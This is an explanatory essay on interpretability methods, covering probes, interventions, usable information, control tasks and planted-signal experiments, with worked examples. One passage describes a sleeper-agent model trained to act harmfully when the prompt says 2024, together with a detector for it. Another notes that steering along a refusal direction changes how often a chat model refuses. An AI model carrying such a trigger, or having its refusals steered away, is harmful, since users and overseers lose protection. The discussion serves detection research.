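# Synthetic Experiments with Planted Signals and Benchmark Claims in Interpretability Research

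## Probes, interventions, synthetic experiments and benchmarks

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally, whereas ordinary testing records only its outputs. One way to test an interpretability method is a planted-signal experiment, in which the experimenter hides a known property in artificial data or in a network, applies the method, and compares the result with the known answer. Benchmarks score a system on a real task, such as answering exam questions or flagging harmful requests, and the answer key covers only the system's outputs. An end-to-end benchmark claim is a claim that a method improves such scores over the alternatives. A paper can contain both kinds of evidence, and it is easy to confuse them.

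The usual instrument in planted-signal work is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's internal numbers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing what they measure. Researchers were already using artificial test material in the 1990s, when they trained recurrent networks on formal languages (sets of strings defined by an exact rule) and extracted finite-state automata from the trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats that work as part of the field's history.

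### Hidden states and directions

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, for each position in the input. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of one, and the list can contain thousands of numbers.

In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the hidden state behaves like a running total. Barez and colleagues write one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as

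new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

where attention mainly moves information between positions and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and anyone who alters the sum at one layer alters what all later layers receive.

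A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, so we can talk about directions in that space. Single entries of the list are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for a property along a direction that combines many entries. It is not yet known how often networks store properties this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect examples of properties that are stored along a direction, such as the sentiment of film reviews, and properties that are not, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They argue that the claim that a property is stored along a direction is only well defined for a stated model, layer, property and dataset.

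A very small example will serve throughout. Let the property be whether the subject of a sentence is plural (*y* = +1) or singular (*y* = −1), and let the hidden state have three numbers. Write the property in like this:

*h* = *n* + 2*y* · *u*, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Here *u* is a direction of length one, the 2 sets the strength of the signal, and *n* stands for everything else about the sentence. If *n* = (1, 0, 2) and the subject is plural, then *h* = (2.2, 1.6, 2). The reading along *u* is the dot product of *h* and *u*, found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The reading is 2.6, with 2 from the signal and 0.6 from the rest of the sentence. If the subject were singular, the reading would be −1.4. The sign correctly identifies the subject as singular or plural in both cases, but it would be wrong for a plural sentence whose other content contributed −2.5.

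### How a linear probe is trained and scored

In a trained network, unlike in the example, nobody knows *u*, so the probe has to find a usable direction from labelled examples. The experimenter collects inputs with known values of the property, runs the network on them with its weights fixed, and saves the hidden states from one layer. A linear probe then computes *Wh* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are learned, and converts the result into a prediction. If the property has two values, such as singular and plural, *W* can be a single weight vector *w*, and the probe predicts "plural" when *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the prediction error small. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex with the standard loss, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

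The learned *w* need not equal *u*, the direction along which the experimenter planted the signal, because training selects *w* for prediction. If the sentences' other content varies a lot along a direction that overlaps with *u*, the best probe tilts away from that direction.

A probe has to be scored on examples it was not trained on. When a hidden state has more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of those examples, even a random one, so a perfect training score is uninformative. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) describes software that runs the standard procedure, which uses separate portions of the data to train the probe, choose its settings and test it. The usual score is accuracy on the test portion, and guessing gets 50% for a property with two equally common values.

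Even a held-out score needs a baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it had been trained, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. A low error at some layer therefore does not mean that the network learned to represent the digits there. Comparisons across layers are more informative. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last probed layer. Ferreira and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on random labels to see how much of its score comes from its capacity to memorise. These scores estimate accessibility, which is how well a stated family of probes can predict the property from the hidden states.

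### Three ways to change a hidden state

Unlike a probe, which leaves the network unchanged, an intervention changes the hidden state. If the experiment includes a network, its remaining layers then run on the changed state. This literature mostly uses three interventions.

Projecting a direction out means subtracting whatever part of the state lies along it. For a direction *w* the new state is

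*h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. In the example, take out *u* and the plural state (2.2, 1.6, 2) becomes (0.64, −0.48, 2). Its singular twin, with the same *n*, becomes exactly the same vector, so no probe of any kind could tell the two apart. The 0.6 that the rest of the sentence contributed along *u* has gone too. This tidy outcome depends on the signal lying along one direction only and on the experimenter using that very direction. In data from real networks, as *Null It Out* (2020) notes, new classifiers can often still recover the property after a single projection, because several directions partly capture it. The method in that paper therefore fits a classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats.

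Adding a vector, usually called steering, replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α scales the added vector. A common recipe takes *v* to be the average hidden state for one kind of input minus the average for another. Researchers computed the well-known refusal direction this way, from prompts that a chat model refuses and prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues report that moving the state along this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. In the running example, the difference of averages is 4*u*, provided the other content averages out, and subtracting it turns the plural state into its singular twin. But steering moves every state by the same amount, so subtracting 4*u* from a state that was already singular lowers its reading from −1.4 to −5.4, far from the reading of either twin. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*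 (2026) observes that a vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on the layers that follow.

Patching copies a hidden state, or part of one, from a run on one input into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce that answer in that context.

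The table shows these operations applied to the plural state. The patched-in state comes from a singular sentence with different content, *n* = (0, 1, −1).

| Operation | Resulting state | Reading along *u* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.2, 1.6, 2) | 2.6 |
| Project *u* out | (0.64, −0.48, 2) | 0 |
| Add −4*u* | (−0.2, −1.6, 2) | −1.4 |
| Patch in the whole state | (−1.2, −0.6, −1) | −1.2 |
| Patch in only the part along *u* | (−0.08, −1.44, 2) | −1.2 |

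Patching the whole state brings the other sentence's unrelated content along with the property, as the third number shows. To reduce this, experimenters can patch only the part of the state along a chosen direction, or choose two inputs that differ in little besides the property. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress the choice of inputs. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt finds where it stores the language. Zeroing out a state would disturb both. However, a patching result holds only for the kind of difference between prompts that the experimenter chose.

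The direction of copying also matters. If a behaviour needs both components A and B to carry the right information, copying a good state into A during a bad run won't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong. Copying a bad state into A during a good run will break it. If either component is enough on its own, the good state will restore the behaviour and the bad state won't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat restoring a behaviour with a good state as evidence that the state is sufficient to restore it, and breaking a behaviour with a bad state as evidence that the original state is necessary to maintain it.

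### Four settings

These tools all work the same way whether the hidden states come from a random number generator or a commercial language model. The two cases differ in how much the experimenter controls.

Experiments with synthetic activations involve no model. The experimenter draws many random vectors *n*, writes *y* into each along *u*, and applies the method under test to the results. Because the experimenter knows the signal's value, direction and strength, any claim about the vectors themselves can be checked exactly, but claims about how a model uses the property cannot be checked because no model processes the vectors. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises a related concern about tests of explanation methods for classifiers. It criticizes several approaches for defining the right answer by the process that generates the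 data, independently of the model. For example, income might determine loan decisions in the generated data, while a classifier trained on that data relies on a correlate of income. An explanation that correctly named the correlate would then score lower.

Training a small model on an artificial task involves actual learning. The experimenter writes the rules and so knows the true value of every relevant property for every input, but training determines how the network represents those properties. For example, Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. The moves determine the state of the board, so the correct labels are known, but researchers still had to find out how the network encoded them. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes trained to tell "mine" from "yours",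 relative to the player, reached 99% at the fourth layer.

Researchers can also plant a signal in a language model that has already learned from ordinary text. For example, they can create a sleeper agent by training a model to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. They know what triggers the harmful behaviour, so they can count how often a detector is right. Barez and colleagues describe a detector built from prompts unrelated to the trigger, such as a question about doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no". The difference between the average hidden states for the two answers gave a direction, and readings along it were higher for the triggered prompt than for the untriggered one in over 99% of pairs. But the researchers do not know where in the network training put the behaviour, as they would if they had written a vector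 directly into the hidden states, as in the running example.

The last setting is a real task, where there is no known answer about the model's internals to check findings against. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, about a short piece of code containing a function that returns random numbers. The model gave the wrong range for the function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the parameter names matter, but it doesn't show which hidden states carry the confusion or what the later layers do with it.

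There is no answer key for a model's internals because developers specify how the model learns, and training finds the weights. Checking one interpretability method with a second does not help much, since the second would need checking too. Researchers can still use a benchmark to mark the model's answers right or wrong, which is enough to compare systems by their results but not to tell whether an account of the internals is true. They turn to settings where the right account is known because only there can they directly count the signals a method missed and the ones it reported where there were none.

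Those error counts may not carry over to real tasks. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read hidden states, including sparse autoencoders, which express each state as a sum of a few learned directions. Earlier studies had found such tools useful for uncovering quirks that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. For behaviours that nobody had planted, none of the three helped an AI agent predict whether changing the prompt would change the behaviour. Their explanation is that a planted quirk tends to show up as a concept foreign to the prompt, which is easy to spot, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. They still defend tests with known answers, arguing that interpretability matters most where nothing else can check it, but add that such a test is only as good as its overlap with the real use. What can be concluded about a real task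 from results on synthetic activations, small models and planted signals depends on the size of that overlap and on what else would have to be established.

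## What it means for a probe to have access to information

Suppose a linear probe predicts from a network's hidden states, with 97% accuracy, whether the subject of a sentence is plural. This is evidence that the states contain the subject's number (presence) and that a linear classifier can read it from them (accessibility), but not that the network uses it to choose between "is" and "are" (use). An accuracy of 50% wouldn't show that the states lack this information, since they could contain it in a form that linear classifiers can't read.

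### Presence, accessibility and use

Presence is the mutual information between the hidden state and the property. Write X for the hidden state and Y for the property, both of which vary from sentence to sentence. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is, and equals 1 bit for a property with two equally common values. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who sees the state and can compute anything from it. Presence is the difference:

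I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If it is zero, no probe of any kind can beat guessing. In the running example, projecting out *u* makes it zero, as long as the rest of the sentence gives no clue to the subject's number.

Accessibility replaces the ideal observer with a limited one, who may use only the probes of a stated family, such as linear classifiers.

A model uses a property at a given layer if changing the property's value in the hidden state there, without changing the rest of the state, changes the model's output. In the running example, the experimenter would replace a plural state with its singular counterpart and see whether the verb changes. A probe score can't replace this intervention, because the probe is a separate classifier that the network never runs. If the later layers put zero weight on *u*, a probe can still read the subject's number from the state, even though it has no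 effect on the output.

### Usable information

The standard way to put a number on accessibility comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from a predictive family V, which is a set of allowed prediction rules. Each rule takes a hidden state and returns a probability for every value of Y. The family must also be able to ignore the state and make the same prediction every time. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family can reach:

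H_V(Y | X) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[x](y)]

Here *f*[x](y) is the probability that rule *f* gives to the correct value y after seeing the state x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for rules that do not see the state. Predictive V-information is the improvement that the state brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, V-information is ordinary mutual information. V-information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can differ between X to Y and Y to X, so its notation includes an arrow.

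The loss in the formula is cross-entropy, which most probes already minimise, so an experimenter can estimate V-information from the losses of trained probes. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends this to measure what a hidden state adds to a baseline, such as the identity of the current word. The experimenter trains one probe on the baseline, with zeros in place of the state, and another on the baseline and the state together. The drop in loss is the usable information that the state adds. Comparing a probe on the state alone with a probe on the baseline alone doesn't measure this, because the state may have lost some of the information in the baseline.

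No computation on the state can raise presence. The data processing inequality states that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function *t*. An ideal observer who has X can run *t* herself, so she can already predict from X whatever she could predict from t(X). But a limited observer may be unable to run *t*. When *f* is linear and *t* is not, applying *t* and then *f* is usually not linear, so the family can contain *f* without containing the combination. Giving the observer t(X) then supplies a computation she lacked. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. A message encrypted with a known public key determines the plain text, so the two have the same mutual information with any label. A reader who cannot break the cipher can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version, and decryption makes the information usable.

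### A property that a linear probe cannot read

An example with two numbers shows how large the gap can be. Let *a* and *b* be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The hidden state is *h* = (*a*, *b*) and the property is *y* = *ab*, which is +1 when *a* and *b* agree. Because *a* and *b* determine *y*, the mutual information between *h* and *y* is the full 1 bit.

Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, predicts +1 with probability σ(w₁*a* + w₂*b* + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When all three parameters are zero, the slope of the average loss with respect to w₁ is proportional to the average of *ya* = *a*²*b* = *b*, which is zero. The other two slopes depend on the averages of *yb* = *a* and of *y*, which are also zero. Because the loss is convex, this point is the minimum. The best logistic probe therefore has zero weights and gives both answers probability ½. Its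 loss is 1 bit, the same as without the state, so the V-information is zero and the accuracy is 50%.

Some linear rules are more accurate. Predicting +1 only when *a* + *b* − 1 is above zero gets three of the four combinations right, or 75%, and fails on (−1, −1). No linear rule gets all four right, because the two cases with *y* = +1 require w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0, which together imply c > 0, while the two cases with *y* = −1 similarly imply c < 0. Logistic regression does not select the 75% rule because its loss penalises confident errors. The rule's output is only 1 away from zero in the three cases it gets right, but −3 in the case it gets wrong. Its average loss as a logistic probe is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

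Adding a third coordinate makes the state (*a*, *b*, *ab*). A linear probe can now put all its weight on the third coordinate and reach 100% accuracy, with a loss that approaches zero as the weight grows. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the third coordinate is a function of the other two.

| Hidden state | Mutual information | V-information for logistic probes | Accuracy of logistic regression | Accuracy of the best linear threshold |
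|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 75% |
| (*a*, *b*, *ab*) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information and low usable information. In this example, a slightly larger probe family makes the information usable. Since *ab* = |*a* + *b*| − 1, an MLP with two hidden units can compute the property from (*a*, *b*) and score 100%. A later layer of the network could do the same, so a model can use a property that no linear probe can read at the earlier layer.

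Accuracy is erratic when this example is run on random samples. Sampling noise leaves the weights slightly off zero, and depending on their signs and sizes, the probe gets one, two or three of the four combinations right. The loss stays close to 1 bit, which is a reason to report it alongside accuracy.

### Control tasks and selectivity

If a larger probe can compute *ab* itself, its high score may be due more to the probe than to the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They compare probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a craftsperson's results depend on skill as well as material.

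The main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the matching control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "run" might always be tagged as an adjective. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise the word from its hidden state and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, for the same kind of probe.

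Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the MLP was more accurate than the simplest probe (92.3% versus 89.0%), but its accuracy was slightly higher on the control labels than on the real ones.

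Selectivity can also change the result of comparing layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang explain that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can rely more on each word's usual tag.

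A control task has to match the shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which tests whether the probe separates successes from failures at the same position. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

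Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. This assumes that only the probe can account for success on the control task, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. Hidden states contain word identity, so control accuracy partly measures how easily a probe can read that information.

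Selectivity can also be uninformative in small synthetic experiments. The state (*a*, *b*, *ab*) takes only four values, and a linear probe can fit all 16 ways of giving them binary labels. The probe would therefore have 100% control accuracy and zero selectivity, even though one coordinate is the property itself. Selectivity is informative only when the data contain more distinct inputs than the probe can label arbitrarily.

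### Simple probes or the strongest probe

Advocates of simple probes argue that a powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from any state that preserves the input, so its success provides little information about the state. A simple probe, they argue, succeeds only if the network has already done most of the computation the task requires.

The opposing case comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information. The loss of any probe *q* is at least H(Y | X), and the excess is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the ones that the probe assigns. It follows that

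I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss(*q*)

Every probe gives a lower bound on how much information about the property the state contains, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a weak probe is a bad estimator, and asking whether the state encodes the property or the probe learned the task poses a false choice. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. A lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, and the most common tag for new words, solves the control task as well as possible. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at looking things up.

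If every sentence produces different hidden states in BERT, a language model from Google, an ideal observer could work out the sentence from the states. The states would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They acknowledge the awkward consequence for their argument, which is that a perfect probe would measure a property of English rather than of BERT. The same holds for an untrained network that maps different sentences to different states.

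The problem also affects imperfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. The estimated information about part-of-speech tags was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, although in theory a representation that determines the word must contain at least as much information about the tag as the word does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such negative results to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data, and conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

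The two camps are largely estimating different quantities, the presence of information and its accessibility. The strongest available probe is the right way to test for presence, which is a serious question when an intervention may have destroyed a planted signal. When a network is intact and its states preserve the input, the information is already known to be present, so measuring accessibility is more informative. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learned the task. They also show that the control task and the baseline Pimentel and colleagues proposed as an alternative have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and that the two criteria largely agree in practice.

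*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can extract a property, without fixing the probe's size in advance. The measure is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to compress the next batch. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until every label is sent. The message is shorter when the probe can learn the property from few examples.

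On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The codelengths differed far more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had a longer codelength (302 kilobits against 173). Unlike accuracy, codelength led to the same conclusions across ten probe settings.

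### Whether a linear probe shows a linear representation

Even an accurate linear probe with good controls doesn't show how much of the hidden state represents the property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) distinguishes two possibilities. In a "linear world model", the known factors behind the data, such as the positions of objects in a picture, account for most of the variation in the hidden states. In the other case, the states are a large collection of nonlinear features of the input, and the factors happen to be readable from them.

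In theory, the alternative can easily arise by accident. With enough random nonlinear features, some linear combination approximates almost any smooth target, and Kutluozen and colleagues derive a bound on how many features are enough. This is the *ab* example on a larger scale, since random processing can supply coordinates that a linear probe needs.

Besides predicting the factors from the state, they predict the state from the factors and record the reverse R², the share of the state's variance that the factors explain. The usual forward R² is the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe explains. The planted signal of the running example shows how much the two can differ. Let the signal be ±2 along *u* and let every entry of *n* be independent noise with variance 1. The best linear probe is right 97.7% of the time, however long the state is. The signal accounts for 4/7 of the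 total variance if the state has three entries, but only 0.4% if it has a thousand.

Kutluozen and colleagues first checked the method in a simulation, passing two known factors through fixed random cosine functions and then a small network. With a width of about 100, an untrained network already had a forward R² close to 1, the same as a trained one. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a network trained to output the factors, and 0.99 for one trained the same way but with a strong penalty on large weights. Both trained networks had a perfect forward R².

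The next experiment used DINOv3, an image model from Meta, and 20,000 generated cartoon scenes with known positions of people and animals. A linear probe recovered the positions from the model's internal state with a forward R² of 0.88. Researchers often cite such results as evidence of a linear representation. The reverse R², which measures how well the positions predict the state, was 0.18, against 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because twelve position values can explain only some of the variation in a state with 768 entries. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of the maximum attainable reverse R² and the random network 5%. Testing a probe on the style it was not trained on lowered the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network.

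Pretraining produced structure that random features lack, but the positions were far from dominating the states. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had higher forward scores and lower reverse scores. The pattern was less clear elsewhere. On two standard sets of synthetic images, the pretrained model had a better forward score than the random network but a worse reverse score.

A low reverse score shows only that the chosen factors do not dominate the variance. A factor also scores low if it lies along a curve or on a direction with little variance, and the network may still use it. Still, the study undermines the inference from an accurate linear probe to the claim that the network organises its inputs along the probed direction.

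### What an accessibility figure has to state

In the same study, the baseline, a random version of DINOv3, had a forward R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, for the same network and images. In the *ab* example, capping the length of the weight vector at 1 reduces the V-information of (*a*, *b*, *ab*) from 1 bit to 0.55, while accuracy stays at 100%. Probe results therefore depend on regularization as well as on the probe family, which alone determines whether the V-information of (*a*, *b*) is 0 bits or 1.

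Training set size matters for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues bound the error of a V-information estimate by the sum of two terms. One grows with the probe family's capacity to fit random labels, and the other is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. The capacity term typically shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes about four times the data. A property can also look inaccessible only because the probe was trained on too few examples to find it.

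An accessibility figure is thus incomplete without the probe family, the number of training examples and the regularization, as well as the model, layer, property and dataset that Lee and colleagues ask for. Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement over a range of probe complexities and giving more weight to comparisons that hold across the range. In an experiment with an intervention, the probe settings also have to be the same before and after, or the change in accuracy will mix the effects of the intervention and the new settings.

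## How to plant a signal and measure the effect of an intervention

With synthetic activations, a short calculation can give the accuracy a linear probe should reach before and after an intervention. If the measured accuracy differs, that suggests a mistake in the procedure.

### The protocol

1. Choose a property *y* and draw its values, +1 or −1 equally often.
2. Draw a background vector *n* for each example and add the signal to it along a direction *u*, at a known strength. The background can be random numbers or hidden states from a real model.
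3. Divide the examples into separate sets for fitting the intervention, training the probe and testing.
4. Train a probe on the unmodified vectors and record its accuracy on the test set.
5. Apply the intervention to the vectors.
6. Measure again on the same test examples, once with a frozen probe (the one from step 4, unchanged) and once with a refitted probe (a new one, trained from scratch on modified vectors).
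7. Repeat with new random seeds and at several signal strengths, including zero.

The frozen probe tests whether the original way of reading the property still works, and the refitted probe tests whether any linear way does. Their results can differ, for example when the vectors store the signal along several directions.

If the background comes from real text, the property also has to be independent of the rest of the sentence. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) altered the grammatical number of the subject in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to supply the verb. If the subject and the other noun, here "keys", usually agree in number in the training sentences, a probe for the subject's number can partly rely on the other noun, and will then mismeasure the intervention's effect on either noun's number. Canby and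 colleagues therefore trained the probes used to evaluate the intervention on a subsample in which the two numbers were independent.

### One direction in Gaussian noise

Let each vector be

*h* = *m* · *y* · *u* + *n*

where *u* has length one and every entry of *n* is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The running example's signal, 2*y* · *u*, has strength *m* = 2.

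The reading along *u* is *my* + *z*, where *z* is a standard normal number, because the noise has variance 1 along every direction of length one. A probe that predicts the sign of this reading is right unless the noise outweighs the signal, so its accuracy is Φ(*m*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is 69.1% at *m* = 0.5, 84.1% at *m* = 1 and 97.7% at *m* = 2. Along another direction *w* of length one, the signal is only *m*(*w* · *u*) and the noise is the same size, so no linear probe is more accurate than the one along *u*. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses an equivalent set-up at *m* = 1, with two normal distributions whose means are 2 apart, to study a score for feature probes when the true labels are known.

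Nonlinear probes cannot do better than the best linear probe, because the log-odds of *y* = +1 given *h* are 2*m*(*u* · *h*), which is linear in *h*. Any information about *y* that is present in *h* is therefore accessible to a linear probe. This model is suitable for testing interventions, but unlike the *ab* example, it cannot show that a probe family is too weak.

With *m* = 1, accuracy is 84.1% before any intervention. Deleting *u* removes the only difference between the two classes, so accuracy falls to 50%. Deleting a random direction orthogonal to *u* does not change the reading along *u*, so accuracy stays at 84.1%. Adding independent noise with variance 1 along *u* raises the noise variance from 1 to 2 and lowers accuracy to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%.

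Rescaling the vectors along *u* does not by itself improve a probe's accuracy, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. (A probe with a penalty on its weights can still gain, since a larger component needs a smaller weight.) If the experimenter doubles the component along *u* before adding the fresh noise, however, the signal is 2, the noise variance is 4 + 1 = 5, and accuracy rises from 76.0% to Φ(2/√5) = 81.4%. Doubling it after adding the noise leaves accuracy at 76.0%. A larger factor before the noise brings accuracy closer to 84.1% but never above it.

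| Intervention | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| Delete *u* | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Delete an orthogonal direction | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| Add unit noise along *u* | 63.8% | 76.0% | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| Double along *u*, then add unit noise | 67.3% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 99.98% |

By the data processing inequality, an intervention that uses only *h* cannot raise the best attainable accuracy above the figure in the first row. It can help a badly trained probe reach that figure. If a refitted probe reliably exceeds it on new data, information about the labels has come from somewhere other than *h*.

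The result for orthogonal directions depends on the noise being independent across directions, which is rare in real hidden states. Suppose the noise along *u* has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise along an orthogonal direction *v*. A probe can then use *v* to estimate the noise along *u* and subtract it, which raises accuracy at *m* = 1 from 84.1% to 95.2%. Deleting *v* removes this gain, even though *v* contains no signal.

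### What each control excludes

Accuracy may fall because the intervention affected the signal, because of how the experimenter fits and scores probes, or because any disturbance of that size does damage. If accuracy does not change, the measurement may be insensitive. Each control addresses one of these alternative explanations.

With no planted signal (*m* = 0) and everything else unchanged, accuracy should be 50%. A higher score means that the background predicts the label. This can happen when the background consists of hidden states, for instance if the sentences labeled +1 are longer on average, but not when it is fresh Gaussian noise.

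Shuffling the labels should also give 50% accuracy, but this tests for errors in the pipeline. For example, if the experimenter tries 100 probe settings on shuffled labels and keeps the best test score, that score averages about 54% with 1,000 test items, assuming the 100 scores vary independently. Shuffling cannot expose a confound such as sentence length, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the confound. The control probes need the same treatment as the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cross-fits them in the same way and gives each the penalty chosen for the corresponding real probe.

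A shuffle tests different things depending on what it preserves. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) took 15 measurements of small transformers during training to try to match points from different runs that would respond alike to a brief change in the training settings. Adding these to three conventional measurements (weight size, training loss and test loss) appeared to improve the matching by 16.1%. Truong then shuffled between runs only the part of the 15 measurements that the conventional ones did not predict. The median improvement was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real data. The 16.1% would have looked convincing against a weaker control from a related comparison, in which measurements made of pure noise gave a median improvement of about 3% after shuffling.

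To control for disturbance, the experimenter deletes a random direction of matched size. At *m* = 1 the vectors have variance 2 along *u* (1 from the signal, 1 from the noise) but only 1 along any orthogonal direction, so deleting *u* removes more variance than deleting a random direction does. One remedy is to plant a second, unrelated property at the same strength along an orthogonal direction. Deleting that direction removes as much variance as deleting *u* and leaves the accuracy for *y* at 84.1%. In trained networks, the experimenter can instead search for random directions with similar variance. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this in networks trained on artificial tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. For each probe direction, he drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest to it in variance. In all 32 cases, deleting such matched directions removed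 at most 0.4% of the network's above-chance accuracy.

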